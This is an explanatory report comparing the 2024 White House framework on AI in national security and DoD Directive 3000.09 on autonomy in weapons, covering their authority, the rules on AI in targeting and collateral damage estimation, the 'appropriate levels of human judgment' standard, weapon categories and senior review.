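# Human judgment over the use of force in the 2024 US national security AI framework and DoD Directive 3000.09

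## What are the two documents, and who issued them?

In the mid-2020s, two documents governed how far the US military could use software in decisions to use force. The older is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or DoD Directive 3000.09 (the Directive). The department first issued it in 2012, and it requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The newer was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) (the Framework). It banned some uses of artificial intelligence in national security work and set oversight rules for others, including some that contribute to decisions to strike.

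The executive branch issued both documents as instructions to itself. Congress did not pass either one, so the executive branch could revoke them on its own, and in 2026 it partly did. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump rescinded NSM-25, the Biden memorandum behind the Framework, along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 also gave the Secretary of Defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the Directive.

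### What kind of documents they are

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the heads of departments and agencies. Presidents have long issued such instructions under different names. The Congressional Research Service (2019) listed National Security Presidential Directives under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama and National Security Presidential Memoranda under Donald Trump. Joe Biden's were called National Security Memoranda, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was number 25, or NSM-25.

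The Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* treats directives and executive orders as equal in legal effect, because that effect depends on the substance of the president's action. Both also stay in force when a new president takes office, until that president acts or unless their own text provides otherwise. NSM-25 could therefore outlast the Biden administration by more than sixteen months. However, Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders* that a presidential instruction has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

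The label can affect how much of a document is made public. Harold Relyea, a longtime specialist at the Congressional Research Service, explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) that an executive order almost always has to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before it has legal effect. National security memoranda often stay partly or wholly secret. NSM-25, for example, had a classified annex in addition to its public text.

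DoD Directive 3000.09 is department policy and ranks below the framework. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 version, which originated in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. It binds the Secretary's own office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and every other part of the Department of Defense. It does not bind anyone outside the department, such as the CIA.

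The Framework applied to more agencies than the Directive, but only to AI used in *national security systems*. NSM-25 defined "covered agencies" as the whole intelligence community, plus any other agency when it used AI as a component of a national security system, except the Executive Office of the President. A statute defines these systems, roughly, as government information systems used for intelligence, for codebreaking, for commanding forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or for some other function critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition excludes ordinary payroll software. AI outside such systems came under separate rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies. Both the Framework and the Directive therefore applied to the Pentagon, while only the Framework applied to the CIA.

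A presidential memorandum outranks a departmental directive because the Secretary of Defense works for the president. In NSPM-11, for example, the president ordered the Secretary to rewrite the Directive by a set deadline. The Framework's authority was slightly less direct. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a body of second-ranking officials from the national security departments, approved it. But Biden had ordered its creation in NSM-25, and had also ordered department heads to bring their own guidance into line with it within 180 days, so for the Pentagon it was still an order from above. Statutes and the Constitution outrank all of these documents. A higher document can also leave a subject to a lower one. NSM-25 let officials keep the authorities and responsibilities they already had under "other laws and policies", and the Directive was one such policy.

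Neither document gives outsiders a way to enforce it in court. If an agency skipped a test that the Framework required and a strike then killed someone, the victim's relatives could not sue on the ground that the agency broke the Framework, because a footnote disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States or its officials. NSM-25 and NSPM-11 contain the same disclaimer. The Directive does not, but it assigns duties to Pentagon offices and commanders and gives no remedy to anyone outside. Courts do sometimes review presidential instructions, but the typical challenge, as Richards described it, is that carrying out the instruction would violate a statute or the Constitution. That argument is much less useful to someone who complains that officials ignored an instruction than to someone who thinks it goes too far. In practice, enforcement depends on superiors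 inside the executive branch and on any pressure Congress applies.

### Where each came from

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. The directive assigned responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and set guidelines to reduce the risk of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" (roughly, attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack). The department made a minor change in 2017 and reissued the directive in full on 25 January 2023.

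Accounts of the reissue agree that it kept the core of the original directive. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, reviewed the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* for the Center for a New American Security. The Washington think tank described the reissue as the first major update since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the new version "revises, but does not radically change" the old one, and judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The additions include a standing working group to support the review of proposed weapons, and a requirement that any AI in a weapon conform to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI.

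Even after 2023, however, the Directive's subject is autonomy, not AI. The two overlap, but a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. Guns that defend ships by tracking and shooting down incoming missiles have worked on fixed rules for decades, without machine learning. A Pentagon official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) said that AI was likely to play a growing role, but that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities".

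The Framework grew out of broader policy on AI. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI across the government and the economy. Section 4.8 called for a memorandum on AI in national security. Biden issued that memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, and the White House published the Framework the same day. NSM-25 described the Framework as the national security counterpart to M-24-10, the OMB memorandum of March 2024 that governed AI elsewhere in the government. In a fact sheet, the White House called the result the first guidance of its kind for national security missions.

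When the Framework appeared, the Pentagon had already had a policy on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. But the Directive did not set rules for AI that plays a part in a strike without being part of a weapon.

### The steps of a strike, and where AI enters

Take a rocket launcher mounted on a truck and parked at the edge of a village. Armed forces divide up the work of attacking it in different ways, and some steps run in parallel or repeat, but the sequence is roughly this:

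| Step | What happens | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A drone, satellite or radar picks up an object of interest | Search far more images and signals than analysts could, and flag the truck |
| Identify | Analysts work out what the object is and whether they may lawfully attack it | Label the truck as a launcher and match it to earlier sightings |
| Select | Someone picks out this launcher for attack | Rank it against other candidates and recommend it, or make the choice |
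| Estimate harm | Staff work out who and what else the strike would hit | Detect civilians nearby and predict casualties |
| Approve | A commander orders the strike or refuses it | Assemble the material the commander sees |
| Engage | The weapon fires and travels to the target | Time the shot and steer the weapon |
| Assess | Analysts check what the strike hit | Compare images from before and after |

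AI can contribute at every step, so its presence tells us little about what kind of system a weapon is. The Directive distinguishes systems by who selects the targets. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. The commander approves switching the weapon on in a certain place and for a certain time, perhaps without knowing which target it will hit. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still be highly automated. The Department of Defense allows it to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target, provided the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

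For target selection, the Directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sends out a weapon to attack any launcher of a given type it finds has therefore not selected a target in the Directive's sense, and a weapon designed for that job is autonomous.

*Targeting decision support* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, or estimates the harm of a strike, while a person decides whether to strike. It is used in the first four rows of the table and does not fire weapons. The weapon that hits the launcher may be an ordinary guided bomb.

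The same piece of software could turn up in all three arrangements. Imagine a program that recognizes rocket launchers in video:

- Inside a munition that circles over an area and dives on any launcher it recognizes, the program is part of an autonomous weapon system.
- Inside a missile that uses it only to home in on the one launcher an operator has picked, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon system.
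- On a screen in a headquarters, where it draws a box around the truck and puts it at the top of a list, it is targeting decision support.

*Defining Autonomy*, published after NSPM-11 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. This chain consists of the programs that merge sensor data, pick out targets, and decide when and what to attack. The paper proposes changing the definition and does not claim that the 2023 text already covers these programs.

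Public debate usually describes the human role with two phrases. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each engagement before it happens. A human is *on the loop* when the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, the weapon doesn't fire in the first case but does in the second. Armed forces accept having a human on the loop most readily when waiting for approval would be too slow, as when many missiles approach a ship at once.

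The Directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". Its glossary category of *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* matches "on the loop", because operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But the wider definition of an autonomous weapon system also includes weapons that nobody can call off after activation. The Directive sets conditions on such weapons but does not ban them. It therefore does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. The Framework used the phrase once, where the White House prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

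## What did the 2024 framework require when AI informed the use of force?

The Framework used several provisions, rather than a single rule, to govern AI that contributes to a decision to use force. It set conditions on using AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, and it prohibited agencies from using AI to take people out of nuclear decisions. It required a longer set of safeguards for any AI that heavily influenced a risky decision. For other uses, it mostly offered encouragement rather than requirements. Neither its list of prohibited uses nor its list of uses requiring safeguards named AI that picks or recommends targets, so agencies had to apply a general test themselves to determine how to treat such software.

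### Scope and the three tiers

The Framework covered AI in national security systems, whether new or already in use. It applied to the function that relied on AI, not to the whole information system around it. If a headquarters added a vehicle-recognition tool to its mapping software, the rules would cover the tool but not the rest of the software. A footnote excluded some activities, including basic research and trials of a vendor's product before purchase.

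NSM-25 is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Framework applied to all AI, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* (2024) pointed out. That breadth matters for the use of force because the military was using narrower tools, such as image recognition, well before chatbots became common.

Within that scope, the Framework sorted uses of AI into three tiers. Agencies could not engage in prohibited uses. They could engage in high-impact uses if they followed a set of minimum practices. For everything else, the White House "encouraged" them to follow the same practices as far as was practicable and appropriate. (A separate category dealt with personnel decisions about federal employees and service members, such as promotions.)

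Some duties applied in every tier. The government had to "employ force informed by AI systems" in compliance with the law, including international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what armed forces may attack. Agencies also had to train their workforce to use AI responsibly and have policies that made someone accountable for each system.

### The two prohibitions that concerned force

Most of the nine entries on the prohibited list dealt with civil liberties, immigration or intelligence reports, and two dealt directly with force. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security (2024), called most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped". For example, agencies could not target a person "based solely" on the exercise of constitutional rights, but Patel noted that they can usually point to another reason as well.

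The first concerned collateral damage estimation, which means predicting the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian property. According to Defense Daily, planners examine the possible effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the harm. US Central Command told the outlet that the military's method was not an algorithm but "a deliberate process employed by trained analysts". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) publish a syllabus for the course that qualifies people to make these estimates, with worksheets for estimating casualties and reference tables showing how far each weapon's effects reach.

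AI can take over parts of this work. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) described machine-learning tools that combine data on urban density, critical infrastructure and possible impacts to predict a strike's likely effects. CNA, a research organization that studies military operations, suggested more modest uses, in which a program could watch the area around a target and send an alert when more people appear, or compare new images with those used for the original estimate.

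The Framework prohibited agencies from using AI to determine these estimates before "kinetic action" (physical force, such as a bombing) unless they met two conditions:

- They had to test the system rigorously, within well-defined uses and over its whole lifecycle.
- Trained personnel who were responsible for the estimates had to oversee it, exercising "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

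Although listed as a prohibition, this entry allowed an agency to use its AI tool before every strike if it had tested the tool and put a qualified analyst in charge.

The entry also covered AI that identifies the presence of noncombatants, so CNA's alert for passers-by would have needed the same testing and oversight. That seems sensible even for a tool meant to protect civilians, because an analyst may assume nobody is there if there is no alert. The conditions were also harder to avoid than the minimum practices for high-impact uses, which an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive for up to a year at a time. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, noted that no waivers were available for prohibited uses.

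The Framework, however, set no accuracy standard for the estimates and no limit on the casualties a commander could accept. The required overseer was responsible for the estimate but did not have to be the commander who approved the strike. The Framework was also slightly unclear about whether a tool "determines" an estimate if it only suggests a figure to an analyst. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) read the entry as restricting any use of AI to forecast casualties in strike planning. This broader reading fits the text better, since the second condition assumes that a person is responsible for the estimate anyway.

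The ban on using AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions had no such conditions. It covered any step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself, perhaps as far as judging whether an attack is under way. AI could still help with those steps as long as a person stayed in the loop. The Framework did not define the loop or specify which actions were critical. Breaking Defense said the rule reaffirmed longstanding US policy. Liang reported that Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping renewed their commitment to the same principle in November 2024.

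All nine prohibitions applied to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing what each one described. If officers had gradually stopped questioning the output of a missile-warning system, the human in the loop would have become a formality without anyone intending it, and the prohibition probably would not have applied.

### The test for a high-impact use

For other AI that informed the use of force, the main question was whether that use of AI was high-impact. It was if the AI's output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, human rights, national security or several other interests. A decision to bomb something easily meets the risk condition, but it is harder to determine whether the AI's output was a principal basis for that decision.

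To trigger the safeguards, the AI's output had to be *a* principal basis. It could be one of several important inputs, but not a minor one. The Framework did not define "principal". For decisions about federal personnel, it used an apparently lower threshold, "a significant basis". On a literal reading, AI could therefore trigger safeguards more easily in a decision about a sergeant's promotion than in one about a strike.

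The phrase "principal basis" came from OMB's civilian rules, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as M-24-10. OMB added the phrase after the draft stage, and the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) described the result as narrower than the draft.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) later interpreted the same phrase, "principal basis," for federal hiring under the civilian memorandum that succeeded M-24-10. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* says an AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Human oversight alone does not exempt a use, because the official's own review must justify the decision.

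OPM's guidance does not govern military operations, but its reasoning shows that whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision can depend on how a person reviews it. For example, a program might label a truck as a rocket launcher. One analyst might go back to the video and reach an independent conclusion, while another glances at the label and agrees. Under OPM's reasoning, the program's output would be a principal basis for the second analyst's decision but generally not for the first's.

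The practices for high-impact AI included testing the tool and training its operators, which is much of what makes an independent review credible. Under this reading, however, an agency that trusted its analysts to check the AI could have concluded that the use was not high-impact, and that the Framework therefore did not require it to train them for that tool.

### The listed uses

The Framework also listed activities for which it presumed AI to be high-impact. Here the AI only had to control or "significantly influence" the outcome. Five entries could bear on force:

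| Listed use | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|
| Tracking or identifying people in real time for military or law enforcement action | Only if based solely on biometrics, such as faces |
| Classifying a person as a terrorist or other national security threat | Only to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty or certain other interests |
| Activities in Appendix I of M-24-10, including "applying kinetic force" | Only inside the United States, when they affect US persons, or in immigration matters |
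| Using malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight | Only if it risks unintended behavior, spreading by itself or damage to critical infrastructure |
| Producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis | Only if AI is the sole means |

The biometric entry would have covered a drone that recognizes a man by his face so that troops can attack him. If the system also used the location of his phone, it would no longer rely "solely" on biometrics, and that presumption would not apply. The entry on classifying people as threats came closer to ordinary targeting, because a strike affects a person's safety. But it covered only individuals, not a program that labels trucks or buildings.

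OMB memorandum M-24-10 presumed that AI affects safety when it controls or significantly influences the application of kinetic force. But the memorandum excluded national security systems, and the Framework applied its list only to the domestic, US-person and immigration cases. An AI-assisted strike on foreign soldiers abroad, the ordinary case in war, therefore did not trigger the presumption under either document.

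One prohibition barred agencies from distributing reports based solely on AI outputs without sufficiently warning the reader. With the warning, they could distribute a finished analysis, but the intelligence entry required them to treat the AI as high-impact. These rules could have affected a strike that relied on such a report.

Neither list mentioned AI that finds, ranks or recommends military targets in general, though particular tools could come under the entries on biometrics or threats. Other targeting tools were not exempt, because the White House called the high-impact list "non-exhaustive" and told agencies to check every existing or planned use against the definition. Department heads also had to add categories as needed and keep unclassified public lists of their additions. For AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Framework pointed to the Directive.

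Breaking Defense described the new policy as focusing on AI that analyzes information and helps make decisions, including decisions about lethal force. This fairly describes the general definition, but the list of high-impact uses gave much more detail on surveillance, immigration and domestic uses than on war.

### The minimum practices, step by step

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices for high-impact AI. These practices would have applied to a program that spots rocket launchers in drone video, for example, if the Pentagon had judged it to be high-impact.

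The framework required the Pentagon to begin with a written assessment of the program's purpose, expected benefit, risks and possible failures, which also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Officials had to assess the data too. If the developer had trained the program on images of desert, for example, they would have had to consider whether it could work in forest or snow. If they had no access to the training data, they had to get an adequate description from the supplier. An agency was not supposed to use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

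Agencies then had to test the program in a realistic context to confirm that it worked as intended and that they had reduced the risks enough. As far as practicable, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the program for its planned use. This reviewer could be an official of the same agency, so the Pentagon could evaluate its own programs. Agencies also had to check for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, which matters more for programs that classify people than for one that looks for launchers.

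The Framework required operators to be trained on the specific program, including its limitations, risks and likely failures, and to have a general knowledge of how it worked. Agencies also had to counter "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. The Framework relied mainly on training to address the White House's warning in NSM-25 that operators who did not understand their systems might be less able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same words as the Directive's standard.

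The framework required agencies to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based decisions or actions, establish who was accountable for them, and keep a process for taking difficult cases to senior leaders. The "and/or" allows an official to supervise the process without considering each decision.

The Framework set few requirements for what the overseer had to be able to do. Operators had to understand the program's limits, see the results of its monitoring, and have a way to report problems. But the practices did not require that an overseer have a minimum time to examine a recommendation or be able to trace it back to the evidence, override the program, or shut it down.

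OMB's M-24-10 had gone further for civilian AI. It required agencies to identify decisions that the AI was not allowed to carry out without additional human oversight and intervention. If immediate intervention was impracticable, agencies had to provide a fail-safe to minimize the risk of significant harm. The Framework's minimum practices had no equivalent, although NSM-25 had called for the Framework to be as consistent as possible with OMB's policies.

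Once the program was in use, the Pentagon would have had to keep monitoring and testing it. People had to review it periodically to see whether the risks or circumstances had changed, and deal with new risks as appropriate. The Framework required these reviews at "appropriate intervals", while OMB required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification.

The framework required a protected way for operators and other staff to report unsafe, anomalous or prohibited uses of AI. Each agency had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, describing the risks of each and how the agency was managing them. Officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties also had to report to their agency's head at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

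The main weakness was that nearly all of this checking happened inside the executive branch. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, noted in Just Security that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. Deeks suggested that the council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, similar to the process that reportedly exists for targeted killings. The Framework instead left each agency to apply the practices itself. In a statement that Liang quoted, the American Civil Liberties Union similarly complained that agencies could largely decide for themselves how to reduce the risks.

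Michael Horowitz, who had recently worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, was more positive. He told Breaking Defense that the policy balanced clear limits with rapid adoption, and that the department had decades of experience developing AI and designing policies for its safe use. That experience is a reason to expect competent testing, but it does not really address Deeks's concern about whether officials had to justify their decisions to anyone outside.

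### The chain of command and the Political Declaration

The Framework made its most general promise about human responsibility in its opening section on scope, where one stated aim was to keep military use of AI accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A government official told CSIS that this confirmed existing policy, under which commanders are accountable for what their organizations do, whether or not AI plays an important role. The promise covers who is accountable for a strike but does not require anyone in the chain to approve each target, so a commander could deploy an autonomous weapon under proper orders without violating it.

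The wording came almost unchanged from the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a legally nonbinding set of principles that the United States developed and invited other countries to endorse. The declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take. It first appeared at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by the start of November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number at 54 by March 2024.

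The Framework instructed US agencies that AI use in military contexts "shall adhere" to these measures. The instruction was not limited to high-impact uses, so the declaration also covered target-recommending software that did not meet the "principal basis" test, provided that it was part of a national security system. The measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence applications, and methods and data that defense personnel can audit. Personnel who use or approve the use of military AI should understand it well enough to make "context-informed judgments". The testing language in the rule on collateral damage also came from the declaration.

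One of the declaration's measures partly fills the gap in the Framework's own practices on human oversight. Under it, states should have appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. But the measure gives deactivation only as an example of an "appropriate" safeguard, so an agency that chose another, such as restricting where the system could operate, could still have argued that it was complying.

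## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require of a weapon?

The Directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate levels" or require a person to approve each shot. Most of its practical effect comes from the accompanying rules on testing, limits of time and area, training, and senior officials' approval of certain weapons.

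### The central sentence

The standard comes from one sentence in the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

This rule is mainly for weapon designers. The design has to *allow* judgment, so a weapon can comply even if a commander later uses it carelessly. Other provisions require anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may fire). The military services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment.

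The sentence covers commanders as well as operators, and it refers to judgment over "the use of force", not over each target. Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that it contains only enemy vehicles and sends in a weapon for half an hour. The commander has exercised judgment over a use of force, even if nobody sees the target vehicle before the weapon hits it. Whether that is enough judgment depends on what "appropriate" means.

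The Pentagon kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it reissued the Directive. Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant, because the phrase had been central to the US position at the United Nations. The reissue replaced "shall" with "will" throughout. Human Rights Watch pointed out that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, but a Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department was only following its style guide.

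### How the government explains "appropriate"

Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, the United States said in April 2016 that there was no "one size fits all" standard and that "flexible policy standards" were necessary. The group complained that it was unclear how much judgment the US thought an individual attack needed.

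Two years later, the United States gave a fuller explanation in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the same talks. The paper says the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of one weapon. It also says less human involvement is sometimes better, citing the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, which can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The US expected such cases to become more common as engineers improved autonomous functions. On this view, the appropriate amount of human involvement can shrink over time without any change to the Directive.

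The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can help people judge well by taking over basic tasks and giving them time to understand the wider situation. Sometimes it helps to take control away from a person altogether. For example, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.

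The United States called the Directive's wording a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons with software that makes some targeting decisions. People can do much of the work of determining whether a target is lawful in advance, so the software does not need to. They can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as they would aim artillery at it. Or they can use sensors that respond to something civilians generally don't have, such as the signals of a military radar. Finding a reliable signature is much harder for a rocket launcher on an ordinary truck or an enemy fighter among civilians.

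*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former Army Ranger platoon leader, discusses that difference between settings. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorized soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The story complicates the case for human judgment, and Ramos grants that AI might have flagged contradictions in the information, but argues that software should inform such a decision, not make it. The Directive's flexible standard allows Ramos's distinction but does not require it, so officials could approve an autonomous weapon for city streets if they were satisfied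 with its design and testing.

### Three categories of weapon

The category of a weapon affects how much scrutiny it gets. The central sentence applies to all three.

| Category | What happens after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | It can select and engage targets without further operator input | Required, with narrow exemptions |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | It can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and stop an engagement | Required, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
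| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Its intended use is to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Not required if it has no autonomous mode |

The word "intended" means that a weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on.

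Drones raise the same issue. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change of orders or software might therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The Directive requires commanders to get specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions from senior review.

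The 2023 text added a definition of "specific target group", which includes a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification in the Directive because it affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. Just Security describes a hard case that remains, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. Under a cautious reading, the drones would have to break off or get new instructions, because the Directive requires that of a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander intended.

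The legal scholar Saxon (2016) argued in *A human touch* that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was already becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example was an anti-ship missile that the US called semi-autonomous, though it could fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The label is correct under the directive's definition if an operator selected the ship, however far the missile flies. But on a long flight, hitting the right ship depends heavily on the missile recognizing it correctly, so the label is a poor guide to how much can go wrong.

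### The supporting rules

Weapons in every category must go through "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic trials, including trials against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later changes require further testing, and these rules apply whichever purchasing route a program takes.

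The tests are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. The 2012 version used "ensure", and both Scharre and Human Rights Watch considered the new wording weaker. No test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, so "ensure" was probably too strong. The new phrase, however, does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. The Directive tasks the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering with overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no figures.

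The limits on time and area are probably the most restrictive requirement. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period, a geographic area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only time. As Scharre reads the new text, the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The directive sets no maximum, though, so a commander could in principle intend a large area and a long period.

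A time limit also guards against changes in circumstances. The United States explained in 2018 that even an attack on an authorized target could be an "unintended engagement" if, for example, the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire after the commander approved it. Human Rights Watch worried that the directive's 2023 version had narrowed this term to force directed at the wrong target, leaving out other unintended harm. That worry seems overstated, because the new definition kept a clause that includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". Human Rights Watch left that clause out when it quoted the definition.

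Controls and displays must be easy for a trained operator to understand. They must clearly show, for example, what the operator must do and what the system will do by itself, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy. A person at the controls is not much of a safeguard if they misunderstand what the machine is doing. Citing studies of cases in which Patriot systems shot down friendly aircraft, the United States concluded that such failures often result from operator error and that better training could prevent them.

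Every weapon also needs a legal review. If it uses AI, it must follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles, which state that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that the relevant personnel can understand and audit the technology. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. This is hard to reconcile with the Directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which is broad enough to include some that nobody can recall. A developer might argue that a weapon meets the principle if it can shut itself down, but the Directive does not specify whether that is enough.

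### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Senior review is an approval required on top of the normal process for buying weapons. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, and each time three officials must all approve. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews, while the third official is different in each.

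| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities to allow it, given how the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits and bystanders | The design respects limits of time and area, and the design and plan for use account for risks to non-targets | No separate finding |
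| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the likelihood and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate and the interface is understandable |
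| AI | Plans exist to follow the ethical principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Legal review is complete |

A working group of officials from across the department advises the three reviewers and can tell a service whether a weapon needs review. A new version of an approved weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

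This timing allows experiments before review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office during the 2023 update, told reporters that the Directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning science and technology work, which Breaking Defense said includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. But a military service can't avoid review by calling a weapon a prototype and sending it to war, because the Directive defines "fielding" as any operational use, including use of a prototype.

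Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only equipment
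- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

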